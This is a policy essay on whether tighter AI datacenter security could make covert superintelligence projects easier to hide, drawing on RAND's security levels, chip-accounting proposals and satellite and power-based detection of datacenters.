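# Whether tighter datacenter security makes covert development of superintelligence more likely

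## The question, and what datacenter security protects

Datacenter security means the physical, digital, hardware and personnel measures that protect AI computing sites and what their owners store and do there. Companies spend heavily to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, in buildings full of specialized chips. Each trained model is stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Developers worry about losing it to competitors. Governments worry too, because such models may help with cyberattacks or weapons, and because the leading developers are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work. That could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual advice to these companies is to build stronger defenses and start early.

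Strong security also keeps out people who only want to observe. Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, raised this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an agenda of about 400 research questions. They ask, "Is security for AI development bad, due to restricting international visibility?" and then ask which kinds of security might be bad. Both questions appear in a list about protecting models from theft, just after Barnett and Scher remark that AI projects fall far short of security that could withstand state attackers and ask how to reach it. So they want to prevent theft, but are asking whether some of the measures that prevent it restrict visibility too much.

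They care about visibility because they favor an international halt on frontier AI development, and they warn that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust each other not to run undetectable projects. Breakout time, the time a state needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts in earnest, is important because other states have to notice and react within it. Visibility also matters for what they call the threat of sabotage, a situation in which states hold back AI development because rivals would detect and disrupt it (one version is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM). For that situation, they suggest security weak enough for countries to spy on each other but strong enough to keep weights and key secrets from spreading.

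The answer matters even if one doesn't share MIRI's pessimism. A government trying to win an AI race also needs to know how far its rivals have got, as Barnett and Scher point out, and presumably what its own companies have built.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored as one large file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, lists only two other things a thief needs to run the model. These are enough computing power and the model's architecture, the layout fixed before training begins, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

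The size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, helps the defender. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that nobody can memorize a file that large or pass it on in conversation, and that a thief will find it hard to move out of a building unnoticed.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make models better or cheaper to train, and they are far less bulky than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away. They identified 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposed a separate five-step scale for protecting it. A hidden project that steals weights can run the finished model at once, but that model falls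 behind as newer models are developed. Stolen methods let the project train its own models with fewer chips.

### The five security levels

Most discussion of how well a developer protects its models uses a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. Its researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software through bribery to military takeover, and used interviews with about thirty experts to score how feasible each one was for each class. They assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers had a real chance of carrying out the attack it defends against.

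SL1 should hold off amateurs, and requires little more than ordinary cloud hosting and good login practice. SL2 should hold off professionals who attack opportunistically. It excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds insiders and criminal syndicates. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which the top cyber nations can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority, but an SL5 system is defined only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

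That softness reflects disagreement among RAND's experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. It seems best to treat SL4 and SL5 as untested design targets.

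The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is working hardest on the last target. Its participants include security staff from frontier developers. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Shielded buildings and redesigned chips take years, so the draft deals mainly with what developers must order early.

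The main use case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a company close to fully automating AI research. Many people expect an intelligence explosion at that point, a period in which AI does most AI research and capabilities rise very fast. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model's economic value at that stage to come increasingly from internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, and less from serving customers. This bears directly on concealment, because the strongest security would then protect models that the public cannot use. But according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's page at its host organization, the Institute for Security and Technology, SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research does on the default path.

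### Where developers stand in late 2026

Leading developers are at roughly SL3, according to informed estimates, as companies do not publish a rating. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, guessed in a talk titled *Security* that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some advanced ones perhaps starting on SL4 and others much further behind. A year or so later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at about SL3 and reported that Anthropic had a few measures nearer to SL4. These include a rule that machines run only approved programs and a limit on outgoing data, though Anthropic enforces the limit in the network and SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware.

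The same essay lists lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026 that fall well short of that standard. In March, a misconfigured content system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day the company began a limited release. As described, none of these incidents took the resources of a state.

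AI companies plan stronger security than they have in place. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was the only company that, as of August 2025, said it wanted to protect its weights against states, while Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4. Anthropic has since postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and to improve alignment, which means making the model behave as people intend. Amodei wrote in an essay that no incident prompted the delay (described in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

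If most frontier developers are at about SL3, a determined state can probably break into their systems today, either to observe their work or to steal it. The measures most likely to prevent rival states from seeing that work have largely not been implemented. The concern about concealment therefore applies mostly to the next few years, as developers move from SL3 toward SL5.

Barnett and Scher's middle setting is hard to find on RAND's scale. Security that stops criminals and terrorists but not foreign intelligence services is roughly SL3, but the scale ranks attackers by strength, regardless of what they want. A state that can break in to read progress reports can generally copy the weights too, so no level on the scale allows the first while preventing the second. If the two can be separated at all, it has to be done through individual security measures.

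### Hidden from whom

A covert project is AI development whose existence, scale or capability someone hides from a particular audience. That audience may be the public, the developer's own government, or rival states, and one of them may know about a project that is hidden from another. A project can also be only partly hidden, as when a company announces a datacenter and its size but not what the model inside can do.

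A 2023 breach at OpenAI illustrates this on a small scale. At a time when anyone could use the company's chatbot, a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. OpenAI did not tell the authorities, so for a time the US government did not know about the breach. IAPS reports that OpenAI had judged the attacker to be acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI was keeping a breach secret rather than a model, but it alone decided who would hear of it, and Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents.

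Employees matter to all three audiences because much of what outsiders learn about a company comes from people who work there, whether they talk to reporters, regulators or foreign agents. Several security measures work by changing what employees know and whom they can tell.

### What each measure stops, and whom it blinds

RAND and the SL5 Task Force sort security measures by the attacker each is meant to stop. The right-hand column below instead shows which observers would lose sight of the work under each measure, and its entries are inferences.

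| Measure | Theft it stops | Who loses sight of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying weights over a network | With a cap alone, almost nobody. With a fully isolated network, rival states that watch by hacking, and the public, which cannot use the model |
| Hardware protection | Reading weights from a hacked host computer, a tapped cable or an opened chip | Rival states in part; the cloud company that hosts the work, and any government that relies on its reports |
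| Shielded rooms | Recovering keys or data from radio, power or sound | Rival states |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Theft by bribed, blackmailed or planted insiders | Rival states; the public in part, if staff become afraid to talk |
| Compartmentalization | One insider carrying off a whole method | Potentially all three audiences, because staff no longer see the whole |
| Secrecy about sites | Some physical break-ins | The public and rival states; the developer's own government, if nobody has to report to it |
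| Hardened buildings | Burglary and armed raids | Nobody, in the case of guards and doors; rival states, in the case of bunkers |

**Limits on outgoing data.** Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in enclaves, small isolated networks in which hardware physically limits how many bits per second can leave. At a cap of one megabit per second, stealing a two-terabyte weight file (16 trillion bits) would take 16 million seconds, or about six months. The same cap lets out some 20,000 words of text every second, so researchers can keep using the model. But an algorithmic secret of a few lines could also leave in a few thousandths of a second. The cap therefore protects weights but not methods, and it conceals very little, since a damning test result is only a few bytes long. The approach also depends on the model being far larger than the outputs people need, and RAND's experts argued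 heatedly over whether such limits work without crippling legitimate use.

The draft standard forbids any connection from the larger network around the enclaves to the outside world. Hackers have crossed such gaps before, but a rival state that had been following a company's progress through its email would find it much harder to continue. The public also couldn't query a model kept entirely inside that network. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could keep serving a model to users at SL5.

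**Hardware protection.** The main technique is confidential computing. The AI chip receives the weights in encrypted form, decrypts them only inside itself, and encrypts whatever leaves, so a hacker who controls the host computer can't read them. Current chips do this imperfectly. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell generation still relies on the host's processor for part of the job, and that commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. Confidential computing also reduces outside visibility indirectly. If a developer rents its machines, the cloud company that owns them can see less of what runs there, and so a government that relies on the cloud company to report suspicious training runs also sees less. However, a chip with a secret key built in at the factory can prove to a remote party which firmware it is running, which might give outsiders a check that they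 lack today.

**Shielded rooms.** Electronics give off radio waves and draw power in patterns from which a skilled eavesdropper can recover encryption keys. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich think today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Their design calls for soundproofing, no wireless devices, hardly any windows, and special racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. These measures hinder almost no one except foreign intelligence services.

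The draft calls for power conditioning, so that nobody can read the machines' activity from the supply line. This could hinder power monitoring, which Barnett and Scher name as one way inspectors with little access might check that a large cluster is not doing forbidden work. Inspectors could presumably still see a site's total consumption, but perhaps not the finer pattern that might distinguish one kind of work from another.

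**Vetting of staff.** The draft has five tiers of sensitivity. At the top, employees complete a disclosure form modeled on the government's own, have verified interviews, are screened again every 13 months, and enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs. Staff in the upper tiers report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and, at the highest tier, accept restrictions after they leave. This makes it harder for a foreign service to recruit or plant someone. An employee under that much monitoring may also hesitate to contact a regulator, though nobody designed the measures to deter whistleblowers. The developer's own government, by contrast, could end up seeing more. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against top states, and one remedy they mention is to bring the government in through classified contracts.

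Compartmentalization means limiting each person's knowledge to what their task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central organizing principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, since encryption can't protect what someone already knows. According to the full RAND text, the measures at the lowest level of their scale resemble what most frontier developers might already be doing. The third level adds formal classification, and the top two could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

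Compartmentalization has the widest reach of any measure in the table because outsiders learn what a company is doing from people inside it, and a whistleblower can't reveal what she was never told. How much damage this does depends on which information the company restricts. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. A company could do that and still tell its whole staff, or a regulator, what the model can do. It could also keep a training method secret while sharing test results. It is unclear whether companies would draw the line there. They may avoid the extreme version in any case. Thiergart thinks that compartmentalization of the kind common in secret government programs would slow AI developers too much for them to accept it.

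RAND's overview of its five security levels includes no measure that hides a datacenter's location. The closest is an SL4 rule that companies treat details of the system protecting model weights as sensitive. Hiding the location would prevent little theft beyond the occasional break-in, because a thief who works through the network or a bribed engineer hardly needs the address. It would, however, make monitoring much harder. Barnett and Scher ask how many AI chips governments could not quickly locate, and they worry about chips placed in sensitive military facilities, where international inspectors would struggle to gain access. Of the measures discussed here, hiding sites seems to add the least protection relative to the visibility it removes.

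**Hardened buildings.** Guards, fences and double doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another keep out burglars without hiding anything important. A bunker's several meters of concrete protect against bombs and make it harder for a rival to see what is inside or to disrupt it, but they add little protection against theft over a network. Barnett and Scher mention putting a datacenter in a bunker as a possible protection against open sabotage, and they also raise the idea of an international ban on putting datacenters in bunkers or on submarines.

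These measures could make a covert superintelligence project more or less likely, in several ways. Better protection of weights and methods leaves secret projects with less to steal, but it can also let a company conceal its own progress from the public and its government. If a developer needs state help to reach SL5, the state may classify the work, which would hide it from the public entirely. Rival states that can no longer see what developers are doing may assume the worst and make their own programs secret. If strong security slows the developers who adopt it, the lead, and perhaps some of the work, may pass to less careful developers.

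## What a hidden project would need, and how it could be found

A secret project to build superintelligence would need the same things as an open one: AI chips, electricity, buildings, money, algorithms, and people or AI systems to do the research. Some of these are much harder to hide than others. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so nearly every chip starts out in a company's sales records. Large datacenters need substations and cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. A state can hide its spending more easily than a company with auditors and shareholders, but buying billions of dollars of foreign chips still involves importers and customs offices.

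Algorithms leave almost no trace, and researchers leave little physical trace, though they could tell others about the project. A project could keep its staff small by giving more of the research to AI systems, but those systems would need additional chips. Outsiders therefore have the best chance of finding a hidden project through its chips and the power they draw.

### How much computing power a state could hide

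The main public estimates come from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026 to show what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. Under this plan, called Plan A, they jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, and each country moves its chips to datacenters that the other can audit. A covert project here is one that a government runs on chips it has kept out of this system.

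The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the US carries out the plan competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), before adjusting for the chance of detection, where one H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. In one branch of the scenario, the project is smaller, with about 500,000 H100e.

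In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the two projects would have about 0.75% and 0.25% of the total. The full interval runs from roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. "Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, because the US might strongly suspect a project of this size and still be unable to prove it to anyone else.

By 2040 in the scenario, the group is very confident that no covert project exists, because it expects lie detectors and methods for auditing AI work without exposing its contents. Without those technologies, the group still thinks someone would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e, but it is less sure. In a follow-up post, *Plan A*, the group reports that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain, so it seems best to treat the numbers as careful guesses.

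A project of this size would also be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, supposes that governments trace 98.5% of existing chips and that China uses the other 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it can. By the group's calculation, China would still need more than a decade to get from there to an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, mainly because it would have too few chips. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e do AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 would have about one two-hundredth of that computing power. Since 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's interval, this estimate is for something close to the worst case.

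All of this assumes a deal. Without one, nobody would jointly count China's chips, and China could presumably hide more of them. But the visible developers would also continue at full speed with far more computing power than the hidden project, and a small covert project is most dangerous when everyone else has stopped or slowed down.

### The power it would draw

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates the capacity of 96 large AI datacenters from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. In late November 2026, the site with the most computing power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100e and 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment, or about 850 watts per H100e. At that rate, a project with 500,000 H100e would need about 425 MW, and one with 1.5 million would need about 1.3 gigawatts (GW). The table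 repeats the calculation for three other large sites on Epoch's list.

| Site | Computing power (H100e) | Power for computing equipment | Watts per H100e | Power for 500,000 H100e | Power for 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 851 | 425 MW | 1.28 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 809 | 404 MW | 1.21 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | 827 | 414 MW | 1.24 GW |
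| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,268 | 634 MW | 1.90 GW |

Cooling and other overheads add another 20% to 50%. At the Colossus 2 rate, the smaller project would then need 510 to 640 MW and the larger one 1.5 to 1.9 GW. Amazon's New Carlisle site needs about 50% more power per H100e than the other three. A covert project that had to use less efficient chips might be closer to New Carlisle's rate, while one that obtained the newest chips in 2029 would probably need less power per H100e than any of these sites.

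Either project would be conspicuous at a single site. A 425 MW site would be only slightly smaller than the 473 MW datacenter in Malaysia that ranks fifth by power on Epoch's list. Epoch compares 1,000 MW to the needs of a mid-sized city such as San Diego. A site with 1.5 million H100e would have more computing power than any on the list.

### What satellites, permits and power records show

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst who had contributed to Epoch's mapping tested how much commercial satellite images reveal. At a resolution of 50 centimeters, the images show large pale roofs, substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating a site's size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site must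 remove. Epoch counts the cooling towers and chillers, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the site's power.

For Colossus, an earlier Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. An estimate that rough can distinguish a giant datacenter from a medium-sized one, but it could not show that someone had removed a tenth of the chips.

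Permits and utility records help narrow the range. The Memphis utility had published the capacity of one new substation at Colossus, about 150 MW. The analyst saw another of about the same size in the pictures and inferred that it would also supply 150 MW, which matched what the utility had announced. Aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines at the site in April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. But the photographs revealed a violation only because the permit was public. An observer of a military site, or of a site in a country that keeps such documents secret, could not make that comparison.

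Pictures can also expose false claims. Khazna, a company building a 100 MW datacenter in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture from April 3 shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The earliest picture in the study, from May 2024, shows construction yards on the site five months before Khazna announced the project, but someone looking at it then would have had little reason to expect a datacenter.

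The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to discovering an unknown one. This is their main weakness for finding covert projects. Even very large datacenters can look like generic industrial buildings, and smaller ones fit inside existing offices or factories. Some designs show no clear cooling equipment, and some sites get their power from a plant far away. Once a datacenter is running, little changes outside except the vehicles. A thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which might show whether a building is operating, though other industries give off heat too.

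Power records are much more useful to a developer's own government than to a foreign rival. An American developer could hardly draw 425 MW from the grid without the utility knowing, and the US government can ask the utility for its records. A foreign state would usually have to steal those records, and they would show little if the site generated its own electricity.

### Counting chips

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images, financial audits, inspections and information from datacenter suppliers as supplements to stronger methods. One of the stronger methods is to verify each chip's chain of custody, meaning who has held it since it left the factory. Counting chips has an advantage over searching for buildings because the observer starts with a known total and looks for what is missing.

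According to Astral Codex Ten, finding existing chips should be only slightly harder than controlling new production. Most chips are in datacenters too large to hide, and investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. Chips could also transmit their rough location using a secret key stored inside them, though anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

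Current export controls give some idea of how well this works against people who don't cooperate. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many have arrived anyway. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If we assume an H100e cost about $25,000, including its share of a server, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 130,000 H100e, or roughly a quarter of the smaller covert project's compute.

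*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records to identify more routes. They include purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asian countries, and an importer that has handled $4.6 billion of chips. Some of the demand was not very secret. Local authorities in western China authorized datacenters that were to use more than 115,000 restricted chips, about 70% of them at one state-owned site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. An approved datacenter may never receive its chips, however.

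So researchers without access to classified information can tell that chips have gone missing, and sometimes who bought them. That is encouraging, but trade statistics show chip flows only after they happen, and give little information about which building the chips ended up in. Most buyers in these cases wanted the chips for commercial or academic use, so they had less reason for secrecy than a state weapons program would. China also makes some of its own chips, which American inspectors can't count without a deal.

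A government that took hundreds of thousands of chips for a secret project would also worsen shortages of computing power at home, and rivals might notice. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports in China in November 2026 that the AI company DeepSeek had put new limits on non-paying users to save scarce computing power.

### Spies, whistleblowers and interviews

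Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features in chips or in devices attached to them, and engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this technology. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence gathering. These could provide some assurance with little preparation, and unlike overhead imagery, they can reveal what a project is for.

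Nobody knows how well whistleblower programs and interviews would work. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are, and whether the law protects them if they talk. A datacenter drawing hundreds of megawatts needs builders, electricians and technicians as well as researchers, but most of these workers don't need to know what the chips are doing. Interviews depend on whether people can lie without the interviewer noticing. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

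Intelligence agencies can steal documents, intercept communications and recruit insiders without the other state's consent. Such spying is probably the only form of verification that rival governments can rely on today, but other countries can't easily check its results. A state that learns of a covert project from one well-placed agent may not want to publish the evidence, because that could expose the agent.

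AI may change which kinds of spying are effective. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely accessible but will also flood agencies with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. If that's right, staff vetting and compartmentalization would interfere with the kind of intelligence that rivals will need most.

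Tighter datacenter security therefore hinders some methods of detection more than others. Encrypting model weights and vetting researchers make it harder to learn what happens inside a datacenter, but they don't hide its cooling towers or change customs records.

### A known building can hold unknown work

Finding a datacenter shows roughly how much computing power is there, but not who is using it or what for. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems. One is to check that no actor has hidden datacenters or large scattered collections of chips, and the other is to check that the owners of known datacenters have accounted for everything they do there.

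The people using a datacenter may be in another country. Lim reports that on November 16, 2026, the US announced rules to stop overseas datacenters with advanced AI chips from providing computing power to companies headquartered in China. These companies didn't need to smuggle chips if they could rent them over the internet. An analyst could measure a datacenter from satellite images without learning who rents its chips.

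Even when the user is known, the type of work can change without any outward sign. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use their chips and publish the share that goes to each type of work. In its example, a company uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable, or 20% if it has agreed to slow down. The two cases could look identical from the outside.

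Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, even under pressure. That is more than four times the 1.4% at the top of the AI Futures Project's interval for covert computing power. Although an audit error is not the same as a secret project, the comparison suggests that known datacenters may have room for more undeclared work than hidden ones do.

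A company can hide a project from the public or its own government in a datacenter that everyone knows about, without smuggled chips or a secret power supply. Physical detection doesn't help much against this kind of project, so access to staff, test results or computing records matters a great deal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, judges that states could verify rules on datacenter-based AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but only by installing monitoring hardware in the datacenters.

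### Why hidden projects could become harder to find

Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange results continually, so it helps to put them close together. In distributed training, groups of chips at different sites exchange results less often, which lets several datacenters train one model over long-distance connections. Running many copies of a finished model is even easier to spread across sites, because the copies hardly need to communicate. A covert project that relied on AI systems for its research could therefore do much of that work at separate sites.

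This weakens the power calculation above. If 500,000 H100e were split equally among ten sites, each site would need about 43 MW for its computing equipment. The Federation of American Scientists study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones are harder to recognize. Epoch generally counts buildings as one datacenter only if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart, so its map would show a scattered project as several unremarkable datacenters, if it showed it at all.

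Spreading training across several sites also has disadvantages. Each extra site needs its own power connection and staff, so more people could give the project away, and slower links between sites can make training less efficient. Above all, the project still needs the same number of chips. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite monitoring much more than it weakens chip accounting.

Falling computing needs are a more serious problem, because they weaken both. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer chips, and better chips do the same work with less power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing power needed for some dangerous capability halved every year. A project that needs 500,000 H100e today would need fewer than 16,000 after five years, and about 13 MW to run them at Colossus 2's power use per H100e. Investigators who can account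 for 99% of the world's chips would be far from certain to notice a project that small.

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project tries to slow this process by getting most of the permitted progress from additional chips and limiting progress from better algorithms, which can leak to covert projects. Chips that run constantly may fail within several years, so a covert project meant to last a decade would probably have to obtain replacements, and each purchase would be another chance to catch it.

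These measures would delay the problem, but perhaps not for long. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and deliberately excluded smaller activities. Astral Codex Ten predicts that within a few decades, unless governments intervene much more heavily, dangerous AI could be developed on the kind of hardware a university owns. States that don't trust each other could then no longer make a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

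## How theft supplies hidden projects

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a hidden project with 500,000 H100 equivalents has about 1/200 of the computing power that other developers spend on AI research. It would need a way to compensate for that shortage, and theft is the most obvious one. This is the main reason to expect tighter datacenter security to make covert superintelligence less likely.

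Stealing a model's weights could immediately give a hidden project a model that it would otherwise need years to be able to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms roughly triple effective compute every year. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the quality of the methods, so tripling it means getting the same result from a third of the chips. If both sides put the same share of their chips into their largest training run, the hidden project's run would be 200 times smaller. By a rough calculation, even if the project learned every new method immediately, it would need nearly five years of such progress before it could train the model that its rivals can train today.

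Stealing weights wouldn't let the hidden project match its rivals, because it would also need chips to run the model. With a two-hundredth of its rivals' chips, it could run about a two-hundredth as many copies. But it would have skipped training the model, the stage at which a shortage of chips is the greatest handicap.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He thought that AI companies were a few years from building systems as capable as people, and that they protected their work no better than an ordinary startup would. He most feared the theft of a model able to do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. China could then run copies of the model and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. The United States and China would both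 rush. In his view, the leader would have time to make superintelligence safe if it were one or two years ahead, but almost none if it were only one or two months ahead.

Aschenbrenner nevertheless considered algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem. Developers were already inventing the methods that later models would depend on, so a company that secured its weights several years later would already have lost the methods behind them. He expected American methods, if kept secret, to give an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power by the time such models arrived. He guessed that export controls made computing power perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese companies. By his figures, about one year's worth of leaked methods would offset that added expense.

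Aschenbrenner's evidence that theft was easy included the case of a Google engineer whom US prosecutors accused of stealing AI files. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted the material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. But Aschenbrenner thought companies could keep such secrets if they tried. Quantitative trading firms protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour, and he estimated that only dozens of people at an AI developer need the full details of any one breakthrough.

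He answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that a 10% slowdown may be bad for one company but good for the country. If every American developer accepted the slowdown, the US would keep a lead it would otherwise lose completely. He also thought that companies could not stop a determined state without the government's help, which creates its own problems for openness.

Aschenbrenner was writing mainly about a race against publicly known Chinese companies. His argument seems even stronger for a hidden project, which would probably discover less by itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make a similar assumption in their model of AI progress, where investment in computing power drives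 algorithmic progress. If this is right, a project short of chips will also discover fewer algorithms, and theft will account for a larger share of its progress than of an open competitor's.

He also predicted that within 12 to 24 months American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China. That period ended in mid-2026, but public evidence doesn't settle whether he was right, because stolen ideas leave little trace and thieves have good reason to keep quiet.

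### What a stolen method is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their estimate on language models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Developers also increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 15-fold a year, so a stolen model that the thief can't improve falls behind quickly.

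Methods hold their value longer because they carry over from one model to the next. The RAND group's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before researchers published it could have made every language model they trained afterward much more useful, though the theft alone would not have given them a model to run.

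Even the most valuable methods can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that the basic idea behind the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They rated theft through people rather than hacking as highly feasible even for amateurs. This suggests that securing the datacenter alone would protect weights much better than it would protect methods.

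The RAND group cites DeepSeek as an example of what good methods can do for a developer with few chips. The Chinese company's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, and reportedly took about a tenth of the computing power and budget to train. But the often-cited $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek also developed some of the methods itself, so the example is stronger evidence that methods can replace chips than that theft can.

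The true rate today could be well above or below threefold. The threefold figure describes a period that ended before developers began relying heavily on later stages of training, such as those that teach models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists as open problems both the rate of progress in those later stages and how much a lack of computing power holds back algorithmic research.

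### How much security would keep in

The value of protecting methods depends on how much would leak anyway. The AI Futures Project has made rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would reach covert projects under three ways of organizing research in its proposed deal between the US and China. It guesses about 67% if developers publish nearly all their research. The figure falls to about 47% if researchers work inside a secure area but can go home, and auditors release filtered reports. It falls to about 14% if researchers and auditors stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside.

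Publication doesn't reveal everything because some progress consists of large datasets and settings that would stay secret. The 47% figure is high because people remember what they have worked on. The group calls the estimates very rough and acknowledges that its members aren't security experts. The estimates also assume that Chinese auditors have access to American research and American auditors to Chinese research, so they don't apply directly to a company acting alone.

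If visible developers triple their effective compute each year for three years, they end up with 27 times as much. A hidden project that gets 67% of that progress multiplies its own effective compute by 27^0.67, or about 9.1. With 47% of the progress it multiplies its compute by 4.7, and with 14% by only 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster progress.

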